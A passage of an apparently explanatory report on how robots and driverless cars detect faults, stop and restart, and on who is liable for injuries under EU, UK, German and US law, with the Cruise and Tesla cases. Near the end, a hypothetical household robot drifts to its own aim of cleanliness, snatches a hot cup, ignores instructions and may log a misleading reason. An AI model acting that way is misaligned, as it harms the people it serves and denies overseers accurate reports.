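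In some systems, wrongly reporting that a step succeeded does more harm than wrongly reporting that it failed, because the robot goes on to steps that depend on the failed one. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) describes an experiment that corrupted a success detector's answers. Corrupting 10% of them did no harm, but higher rates of false success sharply reduced performance. Missed successes did less damage, though the experiment may understate that damage because its errors were independent, so the next check would usually correct them. A real detector looking from the same bad angle may make the same mistake each time.

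False successes can also cause problems after the task ends. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) points out that developers often use a robot's own success signal to label its training data. If a robot wrongly reports that a worktop is clean, robots later trained on that data may learn to leave crumbs behind.

Simple changes have helped only a little. When Navasardyan and colleagues cropped each image to the area that determined the outcome, Gemini's score rose by 2.3 points. A majority vote of the three best detectors scored 78%, compared with 76% for the best one alone. Touch may help more, since a force sensor can register contact that a camera can't see, but FailBench tests only vision. Its recordings all show arms with simple grippers at tabletops, so its scores may not apply to a humanoid walking around a kitchen.

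### Stopping without doing harm

Once the robot has detected a fault, the fast layers at the bottom of its control stack have to contain it, because the foundation model is too slow. The obvious response is to stop, but there is more than one way to do that. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories:

- **Category 0** cuts power to the motors immediately.
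- **Category 1** uses the motors to bring the machine to a controlled halt, then cuts the power.
- **Category 2** brings the machine to a controlled halt and leaves the power on.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. Either usually works for an arm bolted to a factory floor, because brakes can hold its joints once the power is off.

A humanoid stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. If the breakfast robot walks on two legs, a category 0 stop could make it fall, with the hot porridge, onto the 80-year-old resident. A category 1 stop would let it put down the pan and crouch before the power went off, but only if its motors and balance software still worked, and those may be what failed. A category 2 stop would keep it standing but would leave a powered machine with an unexplained fault beside the resident.

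Stopping can also be dangerous when a person depends on the robot for support. If it freezes halfway through helping the resident out of a chair, she may be left hanging on to an arm that can neither lift nor lower her. The safe response would be to keep supporting her and ease her back into the seat, so the designers would have to make sure the robot could still move slowly and hold a load after a fault.

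The International Organization for Standardization has been developing ISO 25785-1 for industrial robots that need active control to stay stable, including ones with legs. Such robots can fall when switched off, so the standard can't treat "off" as a safe state. It covers only industrial robots, so it wouldn't by itself determine what a home robot must do.

*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that safety standards were adapting more slowly than the technology. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) wrote in October that the rules for humanoids working without fences were nowhere near ready, even as companies took large orders for the robots.

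Agility Robotics introduced Digit 5, a humanoid for warehouses and factories, in September 2026. The robot continuously checks for people nearby and can move out of the way, stand still or lower itself to a seated position. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which it drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner. Pras Velagapudi, the company's chief technology officer, said the response depends on what sort of human presence the robot detects.

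Kneeling makes sense because a robot that is low has less far to fall if it loses power. But the robot has to detect the person in time and have room to kneel and working leg motors. Kneeling is therefore a good precaution when people approach a robot that is working properly, but a less dependable response to a fault in the robot itself. A promotional video also can't show how often the manoeuvre works.

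### Finding the cause before trying again

Once the pan is on the table and the robot is still, the foundation model has time to diagnose what went wrong. Xie and colleagues distinguish slips from traps. A slip is a small error of execution, such as a grasp that misses by a centimetre, and repeating the action may fix it. A trap is a flaw in the plan itself. If a robot turns a key clockwise in a lock that opens anticlockwise, repeating the movement will not open the door.

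The tests suggest that the leading models are better at repairing faults than at diagnosing them. In 51% of the attempts where models misread a trap, they attributed the failure to a slip and adjusted the speed, force or distance of the same movement. In another 33%, they treated the warning sign as a normal part of the scene. Telling the models the hidden cause raised Opus's recovery rate from 43% to 93% and Astra's from 29% to 71%. Weaker models gained less because they often got the repair wrong as well.

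Retrying works much better when the robot remembers its earlier attempts. On tasks where the scene returned to its starting position after each failure, Astra succeeded within three attempts 86% of the time when it kept its memory, but 62% of the time when a fresh copy of the model made each retry. *FAR* (Hao, Syed and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that naive retries often repeat the same mistake. Its method steers a robot away from actions that have already failed, and improved success on real robots by 11.7% on average.

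These three-attempt scores overstate how well a robot would do alone, because in most tasks the simulator tidied up the scene between attempts. The first-attempt success rate is a better measure, and it still counts attempts in which the robot corrects its own mistakes. Across all 40 tasks, that rate was 50% for Astra and 47.5% for Opus.

A repair can also break something that was already right. For example, the breakfast robot might reach for the dustpan and knock over the coffee it had just poured. On the tasks where Xie and colleagues tracked intermediate goals, later actions undid a completed step in 36% of Opus's attempts and about half of Astra's. The models they tested seldom rechecked a step after marking it complete, and they restored everything they had undone in at most a third of the attempts where this happened.

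Better instructions alone reduced some of these errors. Xie and colleagues told another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1-Sol, to test its guesses with small reversible movements, recheck finished steps, and change a specific physical choice before each retry. Its success rate within three attempts rose from 75% to 90%, but its first-attempt rate rose only from 47.5% to 52.5%.

Robots can also learn recovery as a skill, but they seldom learn it from ordinary demonstrations, which rarely show situations that require it (*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, 2026). *Recova* (2026) describes a system that practises both the task and recovery from faults in a simulated copy of the workspace. On real robots, further training on the robots' own runs and on human demonstrations raised average success from 23.8% to 77.5%, and adding recovery skills then raised it to 87.5%. When the system has no suitable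 recovery for a fault, a person still has to demonstrate one.

Robots are poor at judging whether to keep trying after a failure. *Asynchronous Reasoning and Control for Efficient Robot Manipulation* (2026) analyzes 231 failed episodes in simulation. In 79% of them, the model stopped before its time ran out, because it reached a limit on planning turns, gave up or wrongly declared success. For a robot stacking blocks, stopping early wastes a chance to finish. But a robot that has twice failed to pick up broken glass near someone's bare feet ought to stop trying, so the limit on retries should depend on how much harm another failure could cause.

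Someone or something then has to check the repair. The controller's own success signal isn't enough, as the missed blue cup showed, so *PhyAgentOS* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate program to examine the recorded evidence and decide whether the robot has succeeded, has failed or needs a new plan. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites a test in which a navigation system almost never succeeded once its verifier was removed.

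A separate checker won't help much if it misses the same things as the model it checks. Two models viewing a cube on a transparent lid through the same camera may both conclude that the cube is inside the box. When Xie and colleagues told Opus to verify every condition of the goal, its success on such hard-to-see traps rose from 0% to 13%. When they told it the cause, it succeeded 88% of the time. They conclude that a robot in doubt should probe the surface with its gripper. In the kitchen, a gentle push would show whether a jar is standing firmly on the shelf, but a second look from the same angle might not.

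### When a driverless car's fallback goes wrong

Driverless cars have gone through this sequence in public. A car at SAE level 4 must provide its own fallback. Three cases in California show what happens when the car meets a situation its designers didn't anticipate.

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi also hit her, then stopped. Fortune (2024) reported that its software misclassified the crash as a side impact and that the car began to pull over while she was pinned between the wheels. It dragged her 20 feet (about 6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

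Exponent, an engineering consultancy commissioned by GM, found that the software had failed to detect where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car itself was (Carrier Management, 2024). Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb, so it had no need to pull over. One camera showed her feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop, but the software detected the legs only briefly and never tracked her. Exponent found nothing wrong with the sensors. It observed that an alert human driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred, according to CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian*.

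The car got the first two steps roughly right by detecting a collision and stopping. Then it acted on a wrong diagnosis and pulled over. Pulling over is safe only if the software has correctly identified what the car hit and nobody is underneath, which is a reasonable assumption after a scraped door. Nobody could have corrected the mistake in time, because at 7.7 miles an hour, the speed Exponent gave, a car covers 20 feet in under two seconds.

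Cruise recalled the software in November 2023 because a car might pull over after a crash when it should have stayed still, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*. A safer default is for the car to stay put after any possible contact with a person until somebody has checked the scene. This default needs exceptions, such as when the car has stopped on a level crossing.

During the San Francisco power cut in December 2025, Waymo cars held up traffic at junctions where the traffic lights were out while they waited for advice from remote staff. That fallback works well only if an answer comes soon and a stationary car does little harm in the meantime.

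Both assumptions are reasonable when one car needs help on a quiet evening, but they fail together when a single event leaves hundreds of cars needing help. If 70 remote assistants, roughly the number Waymo had on duty worldwide two months later, each took 30 seconds per request, they could answer 140 requests a minute. If 500 cars requested help at once, the last would wait about three and a half minutes, even if all 70 assistants handled only San Francisco's requests. A fleet's fallback therefore has to work when every car needs it at the same time, for example by letting each one clear the junction and park before it requests help.

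After California barred Waymo from its freeways in November 2026, the company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, Fortune reported that month. A fallback, such as pulling onto the hard shoulder, begins only when the system detects that something is wrong. The cars that drove into the construction closure evidently hadn't treated it as a reason to stop, and the one that tried to get around the highway patrol seems to have treated the patrol cars as an obstacle rather than an instruction.

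Stopping safely is also harder on a freeway. A car that stops in a fast lane may cause a pile-up rather than the queue it would cause in a city lane, and roadworks often remove the hard shoulder. The same car may therefore need a different safe state for each part of its operating domain. California applied this logic when it barred Waymo's cars from freeways but let them keep running on city streets.

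### Who may authorize a restart

After the collision, the Cruise car started moving again and pulled over without a person's approval. The fleet took much longer to restart. California suspended the company's driverless permit (Rogerson, *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*), and on 26 October 2023 Cruise paused its driverless cars everywhere. Its recall notice, reproduced in *Cruise Llc*, required it to repair the cars before they returned to service. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) dates the restart of supervised driving to 14 May 2024, more than seven months after the collision.

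Whoever authorizes a restart depends on what others tell them. According to documents that Fortune cited, Cruise at first told some regulators that the car had stopped after hitting the woman, but left out that it had then dragged her. The company held the recordings and had a commercial reason to get its cars moving again. A regulator or customer deciding on a restart needs the original logs, not just the operator's summary.

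Machinery law has a useful rule for the simplest case. In the European Union, releasing an emergency stop may permit a machine to restart but must not itself set it moving, so a person has to give a separate command. The rules allow automatic restarts after other stops if they create no hazard. A sensible division of authority for the breakfast robot might look like this:

| What stopped the robot | Who authorizes the restart | What they have to establish |
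|---|---|---|
| It missed a grasp and nothing broke | The robot | Where the object and its own hands are |
| A person came too close | The robot, once the person has moved away | That nobody is within reach |
| Someone pressed the stop button | A person in the room | Why they pressed it, and whether the reason has gone |
| It may have touched someone, or has broken glass near them | The rental firm's trained staff, together with someone in the room | That nobody is hurt, trapped or about to step on the glass |
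| It has a fault that other robots may share | The maker and the rental firm, and the regulator if it has suspended them | That the repair works on every affected robot |

The robot has less authority to act on its own as the possible harm grows, because the error that caused an accident can also make it misjudge whether the accident is over. Cruise's software misclassified a collision as a side impact, which led the car to move again. A home robot that has mistaken a foot for a chair leg shouldn't decide on its own that the floor is clear.

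After a possible injury, one person may not know enough to decide whether the robot should restart. The resident can see the glass but not the fault log, while a technician can read the log but can't see under the table. Requiring both to agree is slow, which is acceptable for a rare event, but doing so after every missed grasp would cause the same backlog at a rental firm's call centre as the power cut did. Anyone should be able to stop the robot without asking, including a neighbour's child who has no authority to restart it.

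A humanoid that stands still while it waits for permission also uses its battery to keep its balance. If it runs for about four hours on a charge, as Figure's robots do, it could fall over before the son comes home from work. It should put down whatever it is holding, move clear of the doorway and sit before it sends him the request.

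## Who is liable under existing law

If an accident involving a robot leaves someone with medical bills, the robot can't pay them, because it owns nothing and nobody can sue it. The injured person has to claim from a person or a company, and needs a legal ground for doing so. Liability here means a duty to compensate the injured person. Criminal punishment and whether anyone deserves blame are separate questions.

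Suppose the breakfast robot spills hot coffee on the resident's arm. Most legal systems offer some version of five routes to compensation, and the robot's operational autonomy makes some harder to use and others easier.

### Five routes to compensation

Negligence means failing to take reasonable care. The resident has to prove that someone owed her a duty of care, fell short of it and thereby caused the burn. If a remote worker was steering the arm and tipped the cup, she can use his actions as evidence. If the robot was working alone, she has to look for an earlier mistake, such as a rental firm ignoring two reports of a slipping gripper. The evidence for that is in maintenance records and design documents she has never seen. Defendants can also argue that they couldn't have foreseen what the robot would do.

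Employers are liable for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work. The resident has to prove that an employee was at fault while doing his job, but usually doesn't have to show that the employer did anything wrong. In Germany, an employer can sometimes escape liability by proving that it chose and supervised the employee carefully. A robot isn't an employee, so this rule doesn't make a firm liable for the robot's own mistakes. If a care company replaced a clumsy carer with an equally clumsy robot, its clients would lose this claim unless they could find a human employee who was at fault. The resident would therefore want to know whether a teleoperator was controlling the robot when the coffee spilled.

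If the same robot scalded a hotel waiter, he might not need to prove fault. Many countries have workers' compensation schemes that pay employees for injuries at work whether or not the employer was careless. In the United States, the waiter would usually give up the right to sue his employer in return, but he could still sue the robot's maker.

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product, often even if the manufacturer was careful. The resident has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. Operational autonomy helps her in one respect, because there are fewer other explanations for the spill if nobody was controlling the robot. But a spill doesn't by itself prove a defect. Human waiters spill coffee too, so she would have to show that the robot was less safe than people are entitled to expect. A fault inside a neural network is also much harder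 to identify than a crack in a handle.

People who keep very dangerous things must pay for the harm those things do, however careful they were. Explosives and tigers are the usual examples, and a breakfast robot probably wouldn't qualify in England or the United States. Article 1242 of the French Civil Code goes further and makes people liable for harm done by things in their custody, which courts judge by who had the use, direction and control of the thing. The resident wouldn't have to prove a defect or carelessness, but it would be difficult to settle who had custody of an autonomous robot. The son directs the breakfast role, the rental firm can stop the robot, and the maker can change its behaviour overnight, so each could argue that one of the others had control.

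Insurance often determines whether there is any money to pay a claim. A law can also use it to spare the victim an argument about fault. Under the UK's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, if an insured car on an official list causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer compensates the victim and can then recover the money from anyone else who is liable, such as the manufacturer. The victim has to prove that the car was driving itself, meaning that nobody was controlling it or needed to monitor it, and that it at least partly caused the accident, but doesn't have to prove why it went wrong.

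Under the Act, a victim who was partly to blame gets less compensation. The person in charge of the car gets nothing if the accident was wholly due to his negligence in letting it drive itself when he shouldn't have. A policy may also exclude an insured person's own injuries if he failed to install an update he should have known was critical for safety. No equivalent scheme covers home robots, so the resident would depend on whatever insurance the maker, the rental firm or her son had.

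### The EU's new product liability rules

Product liability is changing the most. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and covers death, injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and loss of private data. A claimant doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. Contracts can't limit or exclude this liability to the injured person, so a disclaimer in the son's rental agreement wouldn't protect the manufacturer.

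Under the directive, software is a product whether it runs on the robot or on a distant server, so the breakfast robot's model supplier is also a manufacturer. If a defect in its model makes the robot defective, the resident can claim the full amount from either the supplier or the robot's maker, which protects the resident if one of them is bankrupt. The two companies can then divide the liability between themselves. Free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a maker that builds such software into its robot is liable for defects in it.

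The rental firm probably counts as a distributor, which is liable under the directive only if it fails to identify a responsible company, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. It would count as a manufacturer if it put its own brand on the robot, or if it substantially modified the robot without the maker's consent, for example by installing a model that changed the robot's purpose and created new hazards. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that businesses that sell software agents under their own names also count as manufacturers. They are liable without fault for injuries but not for money the agent loses. If the breakfast manager wasted €300 on coffee, the son would have to rely on his contract or some other law.

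**Control through updates.** Manufacturers can usually avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they sold the product. The new directive removes this defence for defects that come from software, updates or missing safety updates within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates, even if it hasn't sent any. Manufacturers can still use the defence for ordinary wear. If a gripper pad wore smooth after a year of use, the maker might not be liable for the pad, although the resident could argue that safe software would have detected the slipping and stopped the robot from carrying hot drinks.

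According to the directive's recitals, which explain its provisions, courts can also find a product defective if it relies on the internet and fails to stay safe when the connection drops. A robot that lost its connection to its server and froze with a full cup tilted over someone's lap would probably be found defective.

Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of its ability to learn after sale. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. Courts must also consider the needs of the intended users, and a warning can't by itself make a dangerous product safe. A robot sold for the homes of frail people therefore has to be safe around someone who moves slowly and may not have read the manual.

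A claimant who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in a form that people can easily understand, which is useful when the evidence is a large log of a robot's joint angles.

**Presumptions of defect.** The claimant normally has to prove that the product was defective, but the court must presume it in any of the following cases:

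- The defendant doesn't disclose the evidence that it has to disclose.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. This includes lacking a log that the law requires.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use.
- Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, especially because of technical complexity, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

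In the last case, the court can also presume that the defect caused the injury if the claimant shows that this is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, for example with a log showing that someone else knocked the cup.

The manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. Member states may remove this defence for particular kinds of product. Where it remains, regular updates make it harder to use, because they extend the manufacturer's control over the product, and knowledge improves in that time.

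Member states must put these rules into national law by 9 December 2026. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives that deadline but no count of the states that have met it. A person generally can't rely on a directive itself in a claim against a private company, so in a country that missed the deadline, the resident would have to use the existing national law or seek damages from the state. Courts must interpret the national law in line with the directive as far as they can.

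The new rules also cover only products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. A robot already in someone's home by then stays under the old rules, which don't clearly cover software and contain none of the new presumptions. A later update might bring it under the new directive, because the recitals treat a substantially modified product as newly supplied when the modification takes place. A 2027 update that enabled an old robot to cook could arguably qualify, but this will remain uncertain until courts decide such cases.

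### The directive that the EU withdrew

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people who claim that someone was at fault, for instance by letting courts presume a link between a company's carelessness and what its AI system did. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. In October 2026 the European Parliament argued over whether to bring it back.

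Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, said that people hold the manufacturer liable when a phone charger explodes, and that she wants the same for AI. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, disagreed, saying that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook.

EU law doesn't help people bring claims outside product liability, such as a claim that the rental firm set the robot up carelessly. The resident could still make that claim under national law, but without the new presumptions. Neither argument describes this gap very well. When software injures someone, the revised product directive already treats it much like the charger. The AI Act mainly regulates how companies build and use AI systems, and doesn't give the resident a general right to damages.

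Existing law is also weak on harm during testing. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a debate about harm that happens before a system goes on sale. The product directive applies only once a company has placed a product on the market or put it into service. A robot that hurt a technician in the maker's laboratory probably wouldn't meet that condition, but one that hurt someone during a free trial in a family's flat might, because a product's first commercial use counts even if nobody pays.

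### How driving law divides responsibility

Driving law has gone further than any other area in assigning duties by level of automation. The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates a new legal role, the "user-in-charge", for the person in the driving seat of an authorised self-driving car while its self-driving feature is on. The user-in-charge generally commits no offence through the way the car drives, for example if it runs a red light. She still has the duties that don't concern the manner of driving, such as being fit and qualified to drive.

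She loses her protection if the car asks her to take over and she doesn't do so by the deadline, or if she deliberately tampers with the car to make the feature work where it isn't authorised. In a criminal case, she has to prove that she was the user-in-charge and that no such deadline had passed. Whether she is found guilty could therefore depend on the car's log, which shows when the request appeared and how long she had.

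According to SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which is responsible for how the vehicle drives. A vehicle that can travel with no user-in-charge also needs a licensed operator to oversee it. Taylor Wessing's *The UK’s Automated Vehicles Act* notes that this operator will typically be the manufacturer and has general responsibility for problems on such journeys.

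Most of this has not yet taken effect. The part of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026 enter into force*. According to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, full implementation is expected in the second half of 2027.

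Germany has kept its existing compensation system for driverless vehicles and added the role of a human supervisor. Under the Road Traffic Act, the keeper of a vehicle, usually its owner, must compensate people it injures whether or not anyone was at fault. Since 2021 the Act has also allowed vehicles without a driver in approved areas, provided that a human "technical supervisor" can switch the vehicle off and authorise manoeuvres from outside. The supervisor has to respond when the vehicle reports a problem, but doesn't steer or watch continuously. A careless supervisor may also be liable, and the keeper's compulsory insurance has to cover that liability.

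This arrangement protects injured pedestrians because the keeper owes them compensation whether a person or a computer was driving. The level of automation mainly affects whom the keeper and its insurer can claim against afterwards.

California's Vehicle Code defines the operator of an autonomous vehicle as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, whoever causes the technology to engage. Manufacturers must show that they can cover $5 million in damages. The vehicle must also save its sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the manufacturer must keep the data for three years. When a driverless car breaks a traffic law, there is no driver to ticket, so since July 2026 police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice. An injured person must still prove negligence or a defect, which is where California differs most from Germany.

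### Benavides v. Tesla

Responsibility is hardest to divide when a person and a machine share control. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is an SAE level 2 driver-assistance system, so he was supposed to watch the road, but he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

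Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame, a defence that had worked before. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, in which the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared the company. *Benavides* was the first such case in which the victims were outside the car and had not chosen to trust Autopilot.

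Florida courts have two tests for a defect. Under the first, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and not using that design made the product unreasonably dangerous. The plaintiffs argued that three features were missing: a block on using Autopilot on roads like this one, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane.

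In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee, who had settled with the plaintiffs separately, 67%. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists Tesla's share of the compensation as $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

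Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. In July 2026 business groups supported Tesla in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They point out that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and argue that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. They also argue that braking for objects beside the road might make cars stop for hazards that don't exist when other cars are close behind. They fear that a company that adds one safety feature will become liable for leaving out others.

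The argument about false braking has some force, because a jury that sees one crash doesn't see the collisions that a system that brakes more readily might have caused. It is weaker against the other two features, since limiting where Autopilot works or monitoring the driver wouldn't make the car brake. The groups reply that neither feature was standard at the time. But a common omission can still be unreasonable, and a system that handles most of the driving gives people more reason to look away than cruise control does.

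The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) challenges only the punitive damages, on the ground that the jury found the driver primarily responsible. Florida's attorney general wants the court to throw out the whole judgment or at least limit the punitive award to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending, with its latest entry dated 9 July 2026. The table shows how much depends on the appeal, and its last row applies the EU directive's rule on shared fault to the same losses.

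| Outcome | Compensation from Tesla | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury's verdict | $42.6 million | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Punitive award limited to three times compensation | $42.6 million | $127.8 million | $170.4 million |
| Punitive award removed | $42.6 million | None | $42.6 million |
| EU rule on shared fault | About $129 million | None | About $129 million |

In Florida, a defendant generally pays only for its own share of the fault. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer's liability to the victim doesn't fall when a third party contributed to the harm, so Tesla would owe the full $129 million and could try to recover part of it from McGee. European courts would probably award much less for the same injuries. But the EU rule would help the resident a great deal if her son and the robot's maker were both partly at fault.

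### What the crash data showed

*Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, a Washington Post report by Thadani and Siddiqui, describes how the plaintiffs spent years trying to get the car's recording of what its cameras detected before the crash. The car had sent the recording to Tesla's servers moments after the collision and marked its own copy for deletion, but Tesla told the plaintiffs that it didn't have the data. In 2024 they recovered the car's computer from the Florida Highway Patrol, and a hacker found the recording within minutes of opening a copy of the computer's contents. Tesla later accepted that the data had been on its servers all along.

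Tesla's lawyer called the company's handling of the data clumsy, and the judge initially found too little evidence that the failure was intentional. Electrek reports that in October 2025, after the trial, the judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations.

The recording showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian about 116 feet ahead. At 62 miles an hour, a car covers those distances in 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. Tesla's lawyer told the jury that the data proved McGee could have reacted if he had been watching the road, while the plaintiffs' lawyer used the same data to argue that the car had failed to warn him. They could both be right. A log can show what the machine detected and when, but the jury still has to decide what the driver and the manufacturer should have done.

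### American bills, and robots that aren't vehicles

The United States has no equivalent of the EU directive for AI. Each state has its own product liability law, and courts haven't settled whether software on its own is a product. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defects in federal court. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the SAFE AI Act, then still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

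The SAFE AI Act would matter most to the supplier of the breakfast robot's model, which could otherwise argue that the robot's maker was responsible for how the model moved an arm. The Act's effect would depend on its final wording. The resident might not count as a third party because she uses the robot herself, while a visiting nurse clearly would. A law about frontier models might also not cover the small VLA that closed the robot's fingers.

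A Florida senate bill would have moved in the other direction for cars by limiting the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems, but it died in committee in March 2026. Its sponsor could file it again.

The federal robot bills offer little to injured people. The Humanoid ROBOT Act and the GUARD Act both address national security, not injuries such as scalds. The Foundation for American Innovation explains that the GUARD Act would have the intelligence agencies assess whether some walking robots belong on a federal list of communications equipment that poses a security risk.

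General safety law still applies to robots in homes and workplaces. In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek a recall of a dangerous household product, and workplace regulators can act on robots in warehouses. The EU has rules on general product safety and machinery. Proof that a company broke a safety law can help an injured person show that a product was defective, but these laws mostly don't entitle her to compensation.

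Perlo and colleagues argue that existing rules for robots are poorly suited to systems with high autonomy and continuous learning, and that liability needs clarifying. Their example is a robotic surgeon that removes a healthy organ by mistake. The new EU directive only partly resolves this case. If the robot was defective, the patient wouldn't have to prove that someone was careless, but the directive doesn't settle what happens if the robot performed as well as anyone could expect and the hospital chose the wrong operation.

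### One scald in three versions

To apply the law to the household robot, suppose its maker sells it in 2027 in an EU country that has adopted the directive and kept the defence for undiscoverable defects. A separate supplier provides the AI model, and the rental firm runs the robot under the maker's brand. In each version of the case, hot coffee burns the resident's arm.

**The robot acts on a request.** She asks for coffee, and the cup slips as the robot hands it to her. Asking for coffee is an ordinary use of the robot, so it doesn't make her responsible for the spill. She has to show that the robot was defective, and its maker will look for other explanations, such as that she knocked the cup. If she did, the court may reduce or refuse her compensation. If her losses are €40,000 and the court puts her fault at 20%, she might receive €32,000.

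Liability depends on who or what was controlling the gripper and why it slipped, more than on the request. If the gripper pad had worn smooth, the rental firm may be liable for poor maintenance. If a teleoperator was steering, the operator's employer may be liable for the operator's mistake.

**The robot acts under a standing role.** At ten to eight it makes coffee and puts a full cup on the arm of the chair where she is asleep. She wakes, moves and spills it over herself. Nobody told the robot to do this at that moment, but her son gave it the breakfast role, so the terms of that role matter. Suppose the role required the robot to leave hot drinks in the kitchen while she slept. If the robot did not follow this limit, she has a good claim that it was defective. If the rental firm had entered the limit incorrectly, she can claim that the firm was negligent.

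Suppose instead that the son removed the limit after the app warned him about burns. He may have been careless, but that doesn't automatically free the maker from liability. A robot for frail people arguably shouldn't put hot coffee beside a sleeping person, whatever its settings. If the court agrees, the maker owes the resident the full amount and may seek a contribution from her son. He might have to pay it himself, because household liability policies often exclude claims between relatives who live together.

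**The robot pursues its own aim.** It has learned to treat a spotless kitchen as an end in itself, and pulls the cup out of her hand before she has finished. She has her strongest claim against the maker in this version, even though nobody assigned the aim. People are entitled to expect that a breakfast robot won't snatch hot drinks from them. Courts must take the robot's ability to learn into account, and the maker can't avoid liability by showing that the behaviour developed after the sale if the learning software was within the maker's control.

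The maker's best remaining argument is that nobody could have discovered the defect. This will be difficult to prove if researchers had already described robots drifting from their mandates, and harder still if other customers had reported the same behaviour. The son's many corrections about crumbs probably won't count against the resident, because correcting a household robot is a normal way to use it. The rental firm could also be liable if the son told it that the robot had hidden the frying pan and the firm left the robot running.

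| Version | Who is likely to pay | Logs that would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The maker if the robot was defective, the rental firm if maintenance or a teleoperator was at fault | Grip force and camera images, remote-control sessions, maintenance records |
| Standing role | The maker if the robot broke a limit or was unsafe without it, the rental firm if it set the limit wrongly | Every version of the mandate, who changed it and when, what the robot detected about her, why it chose to act |
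| Own aim | The maker, perhaps with the model supplier, and the rental firm if it ignored complaints | Software versions, changes from learning, earlier incidents in this home and others, records of complaints |

The robot's own explanation of why it acted may be inaccurate. The foundation model might write "clearing the table for breakfast" in its log before the robot takes the cup, even if something else caused the movement. Records of what the robot did are better evidence. If they showed that it had taken twelve unfinished plates in a fortnight and ignored instructions to leave them, a court could conclude that something was wrong without finding an aim of cleanliness inside the network.

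Most of these logs would be on the maker's or the rental firm's servers, as the crash data was in *Benavides*. The resident could ask the court to order their disclosure, and if the maker failed to comply, the court would presume that the robot was defective. That presumption applies only to claims under the product directive, so it wouldn't help her show that the rental firm had been careless.

It is safer to preserve the evidence at once. In *Benavides*, just powering up the car's computer risked starting an update and overwriting the recording. Once the burn is treated, the son should ask the maker and the rental firm in writing to keep their data, and leave the robot switched off until an independent expert has copied its memory.

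## Whether greater autonomy leaves no one responsible

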